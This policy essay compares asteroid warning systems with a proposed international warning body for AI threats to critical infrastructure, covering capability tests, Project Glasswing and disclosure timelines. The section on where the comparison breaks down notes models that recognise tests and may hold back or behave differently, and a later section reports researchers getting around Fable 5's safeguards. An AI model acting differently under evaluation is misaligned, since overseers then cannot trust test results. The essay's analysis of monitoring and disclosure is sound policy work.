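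Overlap does more harm in some jobs than in others. Governments may learn something from two scientific panels that disagree, but two incident registers would divide the evidence, and companies would report to the more lenient one. Duplicate warning systems could be dangerous, because an operator who gets conflicting advice from two international bodies may do nothing until they agree. Even if there are several institutions, their designers can still insist that only one handles each job. The UN panel already covers the science, and the network of testing institutes covers testing. No institution yet handles incident reports or warnings to infrastructure operators worldwide, so a new body would be most useful there.

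### Signs of a mandate set too wide or too weak

A mandate is probably too wide if its drafters cannot say who would call whom on the day of an incident. The Office on Strategic Threats would have failed this test. So would a technology stability board that tested every frontier model, judged whether it was aligned, warned utilities and wrote the world's standards with a staff of a few dozen, like the Financial Stability Board's. Needing every major power to join before a body can do anything is also a bad sign. Verification requires the participation of the states being verified, but a register could begin with the companies and countries that signed the Paris Call.

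There is pressure to widen the body's remit beyond critical infrastructure. An IPS Journal article objects that the Security Council ignored jobs, inequality, mental health and the abuse of women online. These are serious harms, but they call for different experts, evidence and timescales, and a body that covered them all would have little time for infrastructure such as pump controllers. The same applies to autonomous weapons, which Guterres wants to ban and which states have discussed in Geneva for years without a treaty.

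Weak mandates are easier to recognise by their wording. They use verbs such as "explore", "support" and "encourage", and set no date. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call gave neither a timetable nor any sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth. Sanctions may be the less important omission. Neither the Financial Stability Board nor IAWN has significant sanctions, but each has a specific person or office with a specific task. A promise to improve the exchange of information, by contrast, leaves a company free to decide what to share and when.

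A draft can be tested on past cases. Would its terms have required OpenAI to report the first small escapes of its models in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and if so, to whom and within how many hours? Would the people who maintain permit systems in other countries have heard about the intrusion into Canada's system while it was still going on, or only when the government announced it five days later?

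## Detecting a threat and grading it, as asteroid monitors do

Asteroid monitors decide in advance what warrants a warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) warns governments when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. There is no comparable rule for AI. Without one, a new body would have to decide case by case whether a test result or a break-in warranted an alert to every water company, and it would probably decide late because its members would first argue about how serious the evidence was.

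### From a moving dot to a published risk

Survey telescopes photograph the same part of the sky several times, and software picks out points of light that have moved against the stars. Canal 26's *Detecta posibles choques con 100 años de anticipación* (2026) describes the next steps. Observatories send the positions to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for such records, and specialists use them to calculate the object's orbit around the Sun. A few positions from one night fit many orbits, so the specialists calculate a large set of possible ones. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of these orbits in which the object hits the Earth, with more weight given to the orbits that fit the observations best.

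Scout, a program at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, does this for newly found, unconfirmed objects and looks days or weeks ahead. Another program, Sentry, covers confirmed objects for the next 100 years. The European Space Agency's (ESA) equivalents are Meerkat, for objects that may be only hours away, and Aegis, for the coming decades, according to РБК-Україна's *Захист Землі 24/7*. A group that began at the University of Pisa runs a third long-range system. All of these systems use the same public observations, so a large difference between their results usually means someone has made a mistake.

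Checks by other astronomers have already prevented a long panic. In March 1998 the director of the Minor Planet Center announced that a large asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. Astronomers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated from the same observations that the chance was practically zero, and older photographs confirmed within about a day that the asteroid would miss.

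NASA publishes Sentry's results in a public table. It adds objects every month and removes them when new observations rule out an impact, so a listing does not mean that an impact is expected. ESA keeps a similar list, which held 2,023 objects on 12 September 2026, according to Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів*. Most had less than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in the next century.

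### How IAWN began and who pays for the telescopes

In 2008, the Association of Space Explorers, whose members are astronauts, called on the UN to develop a warning network, as Scientific American's *Will an asteroid destroy Earth?* reported at the time. A UN working group spent the following years on recommendations. According to IAWN, the UN's scientific subcommittee on outer space endorsed them at its session in Vienna from 11 to 22 February 2013. On 15 February, during the session, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave injured more than 1,500 people, mostly through flying glass, according to Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin in *Enabling planetary defense*.

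Governments acted quickly after the explosion, which Crikey describes as a warning they heeded. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations in December 2013, and IAWN started work in 2014. The astronauts and the working group had done most of the preparation before the explosion, so governments only had to accept a finished plan. Supporters of an AI warning network could likewise have a text ready before the first AI-assisted attack cuts off a city's water.

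*Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (IAWN and SMPAG, 2017) lists eight signatories to the network's statement of intent as of February 2017, including institutions from the United States, Russia, Colombia and South Korea and one British amateur astronomer. NASA coordinates the network. If the network finds a credible threat, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes the information to all member states, including those without telescopes.

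NASA also pays for the Minor Planet Center and for the surveys that make most of the discoveries, such as the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS and ATLAS, which began in Hawaii. The whole world therefore relies on a service that mainly American taxpayers fund. This made the service easy to start, since nobody had to negotiate shares of a budget, but it also means one country's spending cuts could weaken everyone's warnings. ESA is now installing its own wide-field telescopes, called Flyeye, and China is building its own warning system with ground telescopes and satellites (Lin, 2026, *China is building early warning system to spot Earth-smashing asteroids*).

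Astronomers knew of about a thousand near-Earth asteroids at the start of this century and more than 42,000 by September 2026. They have found about 99 per cent of those large enough to threaten the whole planet. ESA estimates that they have found only about 30 per cent of those between 100 and 300 metres across, which could devastate a region. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020, but NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. Its next space telescope, NEO Surveyor, will look for the heat of dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss. It is due for launch between September 2027 and June 2028 and is meant to find at least two-thirds of the undiscovered objects larger than 140 metres within five years.

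Astronomers estimate what share of asteroids is still undiscovered from how often a survey comes across objects already in the catalogue. If nearly every large asteroid in a new set of photographs is already known, few large ones can be left to find.

This method misses many comets because they arrive from the outer solar system for the first time in thousands of years. Kendal and colleagues cite comet NEOWISE, which astronomers discovered in March 2020, only a few months before it passed. Its nucleus is about 5 kilometres wide, large enough to have threatened human survival if the comet had been on course for the Earth.

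### Why IAWN warns at 1 per cent

IAWN and SMPAG chose 10 metres as the size threshold because most objects above that size can affect the ground, through a blast or falling pieces. They chose 1 per cent as the probability threshold because higher probabilities are rare, so a warning at that level will not become routine. They called this figure a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late for anyone to act, and thought that governments and individuals could understand it. They also argued that an occasional alert would show that the network is working.

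They set a higher threshold for action on the ground, recommending that governments begin to plan for an impact when the chance exceeds 10 per cent, the object is larger than 20 metres and the date is less than 20 years away. They chose 20 metres because the damage at Chelyabinsk had surprised them. The space agencies' advisory group, SMPAG, has separate criteria for studying a deflection. A small probability therefore leads to more information, and expensive measures begin only at a larger one.

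Size is the less certain part of the rule, because astronomers often know only how bright an object is, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. IAWN therefore states its size limit in brightness as well as in metres.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers grade the same asteroid in two ways, for two groups of readers. The Torino scale, introduced in 1999, is for the public. It combines the chance of impact with the likely damage in a whole number from 0 (practically no risk) to 10 (a certain global catastrophe). *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that within a few years the scale had caused needless alarm over objects that then missed, and that astronomers changed its wording. They changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers", which implies that nobody else needs to act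 yet.

Steven Chesley and Paul Chodas, with Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans, proposed the Palermo scale in 2002 for specialists who have to decide which objects to observe first. It compares an asteroid with the "background", meaning the risk from all impacts of at least the same energy over the same period. New Space Economy gives the formula:

PS = log10(P / (f × T))

P is the probability of impact, T the number of years until it, and f the number of background impacts expected each year. For an impact energy of E megatons of TNT, f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8). Because the scale is logarithmic, each step of 1 is a factor of ten. A value of 0 means the risk equals the background, +2 means it is a hundred times the background, and −2 means it is one hundredth of it. Values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring.

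Asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024, gives a good example. It was between 40 and 100 metres wide and might have hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. At its peak in February 2025, P was about 0.03 and T about 8. An impact would have released about 8 megatons, so:

- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or about 0.0057 a year, which is one such impact every 176 years
- f × T = 0.0057 × 8, or about 0.045
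- PS = log10(0.03 / 0.045), or about −0.2

The chance that the most closely watched asteroid in twenty years would hit Earth was about two-thirds of the background chance of an impact at least that strong in the same eight years, a risk hardly anyone worries about. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, the highest since Apophis. Apophis, which is larger, had reached level 4, and 1.10 on the Palermo scale, before further observations lowered its ratings, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*.

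The Palermo result depends heavily on f. If impacts of this size were five times rarer than in the formula, 2024 YR4 would have scored about +0.5 with the same orbit.

### How new observations removed the risk

The calculated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and IAWN issued its first formal warning two days later, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The warning was addressed to the UN, but it was most immediately useful to astronomers. IAWN's manager, Tim Spahr, said a notification is meant to alert them to collect as much information as possible, according to WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032*.

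The chance of impact first rose from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent and then fell. IFLScience's *Global planetary defense protocols now active following potentially hazardous asteroid discovery* reassured readers at the time that more observations make an impact less and less likely, which was right only about the eventual result. The asteroid's possible positions on the day formed a long strip of space, with the Earth inside it. New observations shortened the strip, so the Earth took up a larger share of it and the probability rose. Once the observations placed the Earth outside the strip, the probability dropped sharply, to below 1 per cent on 21 February and to 0.004 per cent, or one in 26,000, two days later. The Palermo formula then gives about −3.1.

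IAWN published a final notification on 24 February. A July 2026 copy of its list of notifications still contained only the warning about 2024 YR4 and the withdrawal of that warning.

### What an AI monitor could observe

No prominent proposal for an AI body appears to copy the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN). Proposals for a scientific body usually start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is unfortunate because a climate panel assesses evidence over years and does not issue warnings. Carnegie Council (2023) proposed a global AI observatory that would resemble the climate panel but work far faster, and The Ethics Centre wants a panel on AI that reports perhaps every six months. The Center for Data Innovation likens the danger of superintelligent AI to an alien invasion, but it does so to argue that policymakers should not let a hypothetical risk paralyse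 them.

The steps of asteroid monitoring do have counterparts in AI, though some are weak.

| Step | Asteroids | AI threats to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Survey telescopes | Capability evaluations, incident reports, threat intelligence |
| Collect | Minor Planet Center | No common collection |
| Calculate | Several centres, from the same public data | Developers, AI security institutes and research groups, mostly from their own data |
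| Grade | Torino and Palermo scales | Developers' own categories, such as OpenAI's "Critical" |
| Warn | IAWN, above 1 per cent and 10 metres | National cyber agencies, by judgement |

Capability evaluations are AI monitoring's closest equivalent to telescopes. Britain's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such evaluations show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether any attacker has it. Incident reports show what has already happened. Threat intelligence, the information that agencies and companies gather about attackers' plans and tools, may reveal an attack before it starts, but it is the evidence its holders are least willing to share. An asteroid has no intentions, so astronomers can manage with one kind of evidence. An AI monitor needs all three because harm requires a capable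 model, someone hostile who can use it and a vulnerable target.

Hardly anyone can now see all three. The think tank CNAS (2025) complained that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, which share information with the American government only voluntarily. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), who used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center in which companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information in both directions. Companies would supply dangerous prompts and outputs, test findings and patterns of suspicious use, but no identifiable user logs. Agencies would tell companies what hostile states and groups are trying to do, so that the companies could test for it. Regulators and the police could not use the material to punish a company that had provided it.

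She explains that good intentions have not been enough, partly because export control laws can make it an offence to pass on findings that might help someone build a weapon. A laboratory's lawyers will therefore often advise against sharing them. Competition law also discourages rivals from pooling information. A centre with a legal mandate could tell companies what they may share and with whom.

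The plan has large gaps as a model for an international body. It focuses first on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers because Hersman thinks cyber defenders already have better channels. Only American citizens could normally get the clearances. She considers a fully joint international centre too slow to negotiate, and prefers links with Britain's institute and later perhaps with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A waterworks operator in Kenya would gain little unless the centre also produced unclassified summaries and someone passed them on. She does recommend versions at lower classification levels, but mainly for the AI companies.

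### How fast the measured ability grows

The British institute's estimate of doubling times for cyber tasks is the closest equivalent in AI to a calculated orbit. The institute measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and fits a curve through the horizons of the best models of each period. If the horizon starts at H0 and doubles every d months, it is H0 × 2^(t/d) after t months.

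The estimate of d fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute, the later figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models write software. The agreement is reassuring because the two data sets use different tasks, but both rely on judgements of how long those tasks would take people, and they cover many of the same models.

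The institute stresses that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and a rough calculation supports that caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes almost five doublings, which at 4.7 months each would last until around August 2027. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview was already completing every task of that length in the set. The set has few such tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, but neither easily explains a gap of more than a year.

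The measurement is also close to its limit. The institute caps each model at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows in its simulated networks, because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It keeps the cap to compare models over time.

### A threshold for AI warnings

IAWN can use a simple rule because an asteroid's size and probability of impact are most of what a government needs to know. But a very capable AI model that only twelve trustworthy firms can use may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download, so a single test score would make a poor trigger.

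IAWN's practice of asking for more observations first, and for costly action later, is easier to copy. A designer could set three stages:

| Stage | Possible trigger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to testers | One institute finds that a model completes a kind of attack that no earlier model could | Other institutes repeat the test |
| Warning to operators | A second institute confirms the result, and attackers can probably obtain such a model | Faster patching, closer monitoring |
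| Urgent warning | Operators in two countries report the same technique against operational technology | Immediate protection of similar equipment |

The first trigger would have applied on 1 December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. Britain's NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh. Haigh told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, but added that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

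An AI warning today consists of one institute's measurement, one government's judgement, and advice that readers abroad may not notice. Haigh's advice was sensible and, as he said himself, none of it was new, but no institute elsewhere had confirmed the result. Under the staged rule, a second institute would have been asking OpenAI for access while the British one was still writing its paper. The British institute had switched off the model's safeguards for its test, so whether operators then needed a warning would have depended on how easily attackers could get around the safeguards on the public version.

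The third trigger requires no AI test. It would have applied in the autumn of 2026, after the first attacks on supermarket refrigeration. An urgent warning then could have reached shops in other countries before the second wave in November.

The second stage is the hardest to arrange, because good tests are scarce. Zero Energy, the British test, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Few institutes have the resources to build their own, and if they all used the British one, its flaws might affect all their results. They could share half of their tests and keep the other half separate.

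### Where the comparison breaks down

An asteroid's past positions determine its future ones, apart from small effects such as the push of sunlight, but much less can be predicted about a model from its predecessor's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the two newer models solved it every time, so the success rate gave no warning of the change. The institute could have seen some of the progress by counting each model's completed steps. That count would not have predicted, however, that the newer models would carry out original security research by themselves, which the institute reported it had not observed before.

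Models may also behave differently during tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises an evaluation might hold back, or might attack more boldly because it assumes no real system is at stake. Test conditions also distort results in more ordinary ways, and the institute calls its December figures "a floor, not a ceiling". Astronomers have a similar problem with dark asteroids, but they can look again in infrared light, and observing an asteroid does not change its behaviour.

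Frontier AI models are also harder for outsiders to examine than asteroids. Nobody owns the sky, so an amateur with a good telescope can check NASA's work, and scientists share asteroid observations across political divides, according to РБК-Україна. A frontier model sits on a company's computers, and most outsiders see only the version that the company sells. Open-weight models are an exception. Institutes in any country, including China and Russia, could test them without asking the developer's permission, compare results and get used to working together. They would miss the most advanced models, which are usually closed, but they would cover the ones that criminals can use most freely.

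The biggest obstacle to an AI Palermo scale is the lack of a background rate, f. Astronomers can estimate theirs by counting impacts. Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux*, which measures the rate with US government satellite sensors, reports that a car-sized rock hits the atmosphere about once a year and a house-sized one every few decades. No AI-assisted outage of critical infrastructure has been confirmed, but f could still be well above zero. If such outages occurred at random and at a steady rate, eight months without one, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to early December, would be compatible with as many as four a year at 95 per cent confidence.

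The rate of serious attacks is unlikely to be steady either. The Palermo formula multiplies f by T because asteroids do not become more frequent from one year to the next. If the rate of serious attacks doubled every 4.7 months along with the length of tasks, which nobody has shown, the expected number over two years would be about 19 times today's yearly rate. The formula would give only twice that rate. An underestimate of that size raises the score by almost a whole point, which would have changed 2024 YR4's score from slightly negative to clearly positive.

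Analysts estimate the probability of AI threats by judgement. When the NCSC called AI-powered ransomware attacks on British infrastructure "highly likely" by 2028, it used a phrase that normally means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent in British official assessments. Such a forecast is useful, but a second centre cannot recalculate it the way the one in Pisa recalculates asteroid impact probabilities, because the reasoning includes secret information and the analysts' experience.

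An AI body could therefore develop a scale like Torino, with a few levels described in plain words, but not one like Palermo. Space.com's *Asteroid Impact Threat* reports that a group of experts once advised IAWN to develop a scale without probabilities and to hire a full-time communications officer. Both would suit an AI body. A hospital's computer manager has little use for a logarithmic score and needs to know whether staff must work through the weekend.

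One of the astronomers' methods could help measure how exposed the equipment is, which the tests of 2026 hardly did. Two institutes would have different models search the same pump-control software for flaws, then compare the lists. The less the lists overlap, the more easily found flaws probably remain. The estimate would be rough, because models trained on similar material tend to find similar flaws.

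AI threats resemble comets more than asteroids because they can appear late, move fast and come from a direction that no survey covers. Planning for comets means keeping a response ready before any particular comet is found. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made a similar point about AI, warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

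### Recognising missed threats and false alarms

Astronomers learn that they missed an asteroid when it explodes in the atmosphere, as happened over Chelyabinsk. Satellites record smaller explosions even over empty ocean, so astronomers can compare a year's impacts with those they predicted.

Missed AI threats are much easier to overlook. A company may not know that it had an intruder or that the intruder used AI, or it may prefer to keep quiet. Misses in testing are clearer. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Zero Energy had originally been expected to withstand AI models until next year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. It fell the first time the institute used it. A monitoring body should treat such a result as a failed forecast and look for the reason, much as IAWN changed the size limit in its criteria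 after Chelyabinsk.

False alarms about asteroids also resolve themselves. In the summer of 2024 ESA's systems found an object more than 50 metres wide with up to a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 40 days. An urgent check showed that it was JUICE, ESA's own spacecraft, on a planned pass by the Earth. The warning about 2024 YR4, by contrast, involved no mistake. If IAWN issues a hundred warnings about asteroids that each have a 3 per cent chance of impact, about 97 of the asteroids should miss. If IAWN never had to withdraw a warning, it would be issuing them too late.

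If no attack has followed a warning about an AI threat, the danger may have been imaginary, operators may have patched their systems in time, or the attackers may be waiting. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company disputed the decision, saying it was triggered by a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Access returned on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman says the response was improvised because there was no shared factual basis. Without one, outsiders still cannot tell whether the eighteen-day shutdown prevented an attack or was a response to a minor problem.

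An AI body could make its errors easier to see by attaching a dated, checkable prediction to every warning. For instance, it might predict that at least three operators will report a certain technique by March, and state what result would lead it to withdraw the alert. In March it would publish the count, even if the prediction was wrong. By contrast, Britain's prediction of how long Zero Energy would remain unsolved became public only in a minister's interview, after two models had solved it.

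## Warning defenders without helping attackers

Astronomers can publish an asteroid's orbit as soon as they have calculated it, because publishing it does not make an impact more likely. A detailed account of a flaw in a pump controller, however, lets anyone attack every controller of that type that its owner has not patched.

Even a vague warning can help attackers, because once they learn that a program has a serious flaw, they can use an AI model to search for it. A patch also helps them, since comparing the old code with the new shows what the maker changed. Defenders therefore need to keep the flaw secret until a patch exists and then install it very quickly, and an international body would have to arrange both.

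### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers already customarily practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a vulnerability about it before telling the public. The timings below come from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), which follows the industry's usual 90-day rule.

| Step | Who acts | Timing |
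|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw privately | The finder | As soon as possible |
| Write and release a patch | The software's maker or maintainer | Within 90 days, plus 14 if the work is going well |
| Bring in an outside coordinator | The finder | If the maker has not replied after 30 days |
| Install the patch | Every operator | Ideally within 45 days of its release |
| Publish full technical details | The finder | About 45 days after the patch, or at the deadline if there is no patch |

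If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, Anthropic shortens the 90 days to seven, with a possible extension of seven more. It also tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports at once.

The deadline exists because some makers used to ignore private reports for years. The threat of publication gives them a reason to act, but it works less well for infrastructure. If the maker of an old controller misses the deadline, publication embarrasses the maker but also exposes the waterworks that bought the controller to attack.

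The 45 days for installing patches are also optimistic. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw, and 59 days later the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. The affected machines were mostly ordinary office computers, which are much easier to update than a computer that controls a pump.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing tested whether defenders could get a head start by receiving a dangerous model, Mythos Preview, before anyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) named eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model and could use it to scan their own systems and open-source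 software. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it.

In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. A later survey of some of the partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

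Repairs are easiest to follow in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself and tracks on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
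| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, while the number reported to them rose by about 3,500. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the queue even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real queue is probably shorter, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports are wrong.

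Checking the reports is also slow. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2 per cent real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. That left about 28,000 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, the project's best-known critic, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than 629. Poireault (2026) repeated his figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966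 candidates, which makes the result look worse than it is because maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as repeats among the company's own findings. But Garrity also reads their increase, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that others are finding the same flaws while Anthropic waits.

His criticism of the unchecked reports is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data on a vast number of devices, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Curl has been examined unusually closely, so it may not be typical, but reports like these take time that maintainers could spend on dangerous flaws.

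Companies that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a less capable model. These companies had their own staff to make the repairs and did not need to persuade volunteers. Several open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Most of the money has gone to finding flaws. At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can also help with writing patches, but they do not pay maintainers to check those patches. An international body with a small budget could do more good by paying for repairs than for more scans.

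### Why operational technology is last in line

Some of the flaws on Anthropic's list are in software that controls physical equipment. One, which Anthropic rates as high severity, is in open62541, an open-source implementation of a standard that industrial machines use to exchange data. The maintainers' patch protects a factory or waterworks only after the maker of each controller builds it into its own software and tests it, and the operator then installs the new version. The operator may have to wait for an annual maintenance shutdown to do this.

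Many operators do not know what code their equipment contains. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. The library's maintainers fixed the flaw, but a hospital whose infusion pump contains an old copy of the library may never learn that the announcement of the flaw applied to its pump.

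An international body for infrastructure could help by asking manufacturers for lists of the components in their products and checking each new flaw against them. A waterworks would then get a warning about the specific model of controller it uses. The lists would have to stay confidential, since an attacker could also use them to find vulnerable products.

Large companies are struggling with the volume too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the published flaws reported by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and Linux. In June 2026 they together reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in any month before Mythos Preview was announced. Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in finding flaws may explain part of the increase. Whatever the cause, an operator with two technicians still has to read each announcement.

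Such an operator needs to know which three patches matter this week, and what to do about a machine that cannot be patched. The operator can often disconnect the machine from the internet or restrict who can send it commands. A warning can recommend either measure without explaining how the attack works.

### Who was left out of Glasswing

Most utilities did not get the early start. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to ration a scarce resource, but it leaves out the town waterworks unless its software supplier is a partner.

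Partners also worked under confidentiality terms at first, having asked for protection because they feared that attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic relaxed the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators, governments, maintainers and the public, within the usual limits of responsible disclosure, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). During the first six weeks, a hospital outside the project may therefore have had to wait to learn about a flaw that its supplier already knew about.

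OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of access. CNA reports that the least restricted level is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and that Anthropic and the US government vet each organisation together. A foreign grid operator that wants this level of access therefore needs approval from both Anthropic and the US government.

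### The access disputes of 2026

Foreign defenders can lose that help quickly, as happened in June. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small group of defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

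The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is defending its own product, but anyone with those other models can repeat the comparison, and the government's letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

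American institutions got their access back first. MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad. During the dispute, the European Commission had warned that security measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

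One idea raised in the G7 was to guarantee "trusted partners" access. Such a guarantee would not have helped in June if Washington could have withdrawn it within hours. It would be more useful if it required a notice period and written reasons for withdrawal, and let defenders finish repairs they had begun. A G7 list would still leave out most of the world's waterworks.

Even Britain, a G7 member whose AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, lost some of its access in September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States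 had the model.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American testers had finished with Astra before the institute received it.

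On 12 October Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test the leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about that.

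Nearly all the models that could support a warning service belong to companies that one government can suddenly restrict. A body that depends on these models needs a written agreement with that government. It also needs a reserve of open-weight models, which may find fewer flaws but which nobody can switch off.

### Who should hear first, and what

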